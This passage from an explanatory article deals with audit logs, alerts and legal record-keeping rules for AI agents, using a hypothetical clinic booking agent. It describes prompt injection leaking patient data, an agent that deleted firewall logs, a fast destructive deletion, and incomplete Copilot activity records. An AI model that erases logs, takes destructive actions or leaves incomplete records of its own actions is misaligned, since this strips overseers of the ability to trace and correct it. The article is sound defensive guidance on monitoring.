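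This method shows whether someone has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was true or whether the software recorded everything. Copilot's incomplete records would have passed such a test, because nobody had altered them. Booth and colleagues treat the wider problem as unsolved. They ask how to ensure that agents log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. Actions are easier to record than intent, because ordinary software can observe a tool call but cannot directly observe an intention.

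Some deletions are legitimate, because logs take up space and contain personal data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise holding every request to delete logs until a person reviews and approves it. In their example of the agent that cleared the firewall logs while installing an update, this rule would have kept the logs in place and alerted a reviewer. The reviewer should be someone other than the requester. Routine deletion after a fixed period can be automatic, provided neither the agent nor its users can change the period.

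### Alerts that suspend access

Agents can act faster than people can read. The agencies recommend setting rules in advance that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that an earlier CERT-In blueprint also advises continuous monitoring, audit logs and an emergency shutdown for agents.

The clinic might suspend its agent if, during a single task, the agent reads more than 20 patients' records, sends an attachment to a new address or has several calls refused in a row. The software that handles tool calls would then refuse all requests from the agent. The token service would also stop issuing it tokens, although existing tokens might still work until they expired.

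If one ordinary task in 200 crosses a limit, a clinic with 100 bookings a day will have a false alarm about every two days. Staff who see too many false alarms may raise the limit or restart the agent without investigating. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to stop the clinic from taking bookings. Suspending only part of the agent's access reduces that risk. For instance, the agent could keep offering open appointment times but lose access to records and attachments until somebody has examined the log.

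An alert also comes after the event that triggers it, which may be too late for a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS. To prevent damage from a single call, the clinic has to rely on limits that apply before the call, such as the database's row limits. Alerts are more useful against attacks that need many steps.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules illustrate how differently the law treats logs:

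| Rule | What it requires | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic recording of events | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| HIPAA | Recording and examining activity in systems with electronic health information | Six years for required documentation; no separate period for raw logs |
| PCI DSS | Logs of access to card data and the systems that handle it | At least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available |

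The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act does not list what a log must contain for most systems, but it does for certain systems that identify people by physical features such as their faces. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

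Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a supplier runs a clinic's whole agent, the clinic may hold very few of these logs. The Act sets the same minimum for companies that provide high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy.

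These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, such as medical devices.

The clinic's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk if it only moved appointments. An agent that ranked emergency patients by urgency could count, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage. In either case, the clinic should keep logs to meet its GDPR duties.

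HIPAA requires healthcare organisations to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information and to review those records regularly, but leaves the details to each organisation. Its six-year retention period applies to documents such as security policies and to records of actions that the rules require organisations to document. Whether it covers a particular access log is sometimes debatable, so a cautious clinic may keep the logs it relies on to show compliance for the full six years. Korman raised HIPAA in his complaint about Copilot because a healthcare organisation could have been relying on Microsoft's incomplete log to meet its duty to record activity.

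PCI DSS is more specific, requiring each log entry to identify the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the action succeeded, where the event originated and what it affected. The organisation must also protect its logs from alteration and review the most important ones every day. But a log can contain all these details without recording what an agent read before it acted, so an organisation can comply with the standard and still be unable to trace an injected instruction.

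### When the log becomes a leak

A full log would be the best record for an investigator, but it would also duplicate the clinic's most sensitive data. If the agent ran a query without its filter and the software logged the result, the log would contain 40,000 names and phone numbers. It might also contain test results, payment-card codes from patients' e-mails, passwords from error messages, and web addresses with a diagnosis in the query string.

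Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting sensitive content in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, because administrators could read it. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could also search the log for company secrets. The warning is more credible because Splunk sells log analysis software and so has a commercial interest in collecting more data.

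Data minimisation applies to logs too, and the GDPR limits how long the clinic may keep personal data. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Even with these limits, the clinic still needs a log to protect patients properly and find out who was affected by a breach. It has to decide which details an investigation would need.

**Redaction** removes or replaces sensitive details before the software writes the entry. The good log entry does this by listing a code for each patient instead of a name. The clinic must use a secret key to calculate these codes. If it calculated a fingerprint of each patient number without a key, anyone with the log could calculate all 40,000 fingerprints in moments and match them to patients. Passwords and tokens should never enter the log. A token's serial number is enough to identify which one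 to cancel, so investigators lose almost nothing when the token itself is left out.

Other redactions would hinder an investigation more. If the software deletes every query string, the log won't show what data left the clinic in a web address. If the agent had leaked the three patients' details that way instead of by e-mail, the investigator would know only that 12 patients' records were in the context at the time, and the clinic might have to notify all 12. Redacting the text of incoming e-mails would be worse, because the injected instruction could be removed along with the patient's details.

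**Restricted access** lets the clinic keep such text while reducing the number of people who can read it. The main log could hold the codes, times and policy decisions, and an encrypted archive could hold the e-mails, web addresses and attachments. Opening the archive might require two people, and the software would record each opening. This slows urgent investigations. If an alert went off at 3 a.m., the clinic might have to suspend the agent for several hours before anyone could read the message that triggered it.

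**Limited retention** reduces how much data a thief could find in the log at any time. It hampers an investigation most when a break-in stays hidden for a long time. In the Drift case, about five months passed between the first break-in and the thefts from customers. A company that kept logs for only 90 days would have lost its records of the start of such an attack before it knew there was anything to investigate.

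The clinic could, for example, keep the sealed archive for 30 days and the main log for 12 months, and stop all deletion as soon as it suspected an incident. If it discovered a leak after 60 days, it could still identify the 12 patients from the codes, but it could no longer open the attachment to confirm that only three were affected.

Deleting data early can also conflict with tamper protection, since removing an entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. The clinic can avoid this by encrypting each patient's details with a separate key and calculating the fingerprints from the encrypted text. To delete a patient's details, it destroys the key. The entry stays in place and the chain still matches, but nobody can read the details. The clinic then has to protect and manage 40,000 keys, and losing one would make evidence permanently unreadable.
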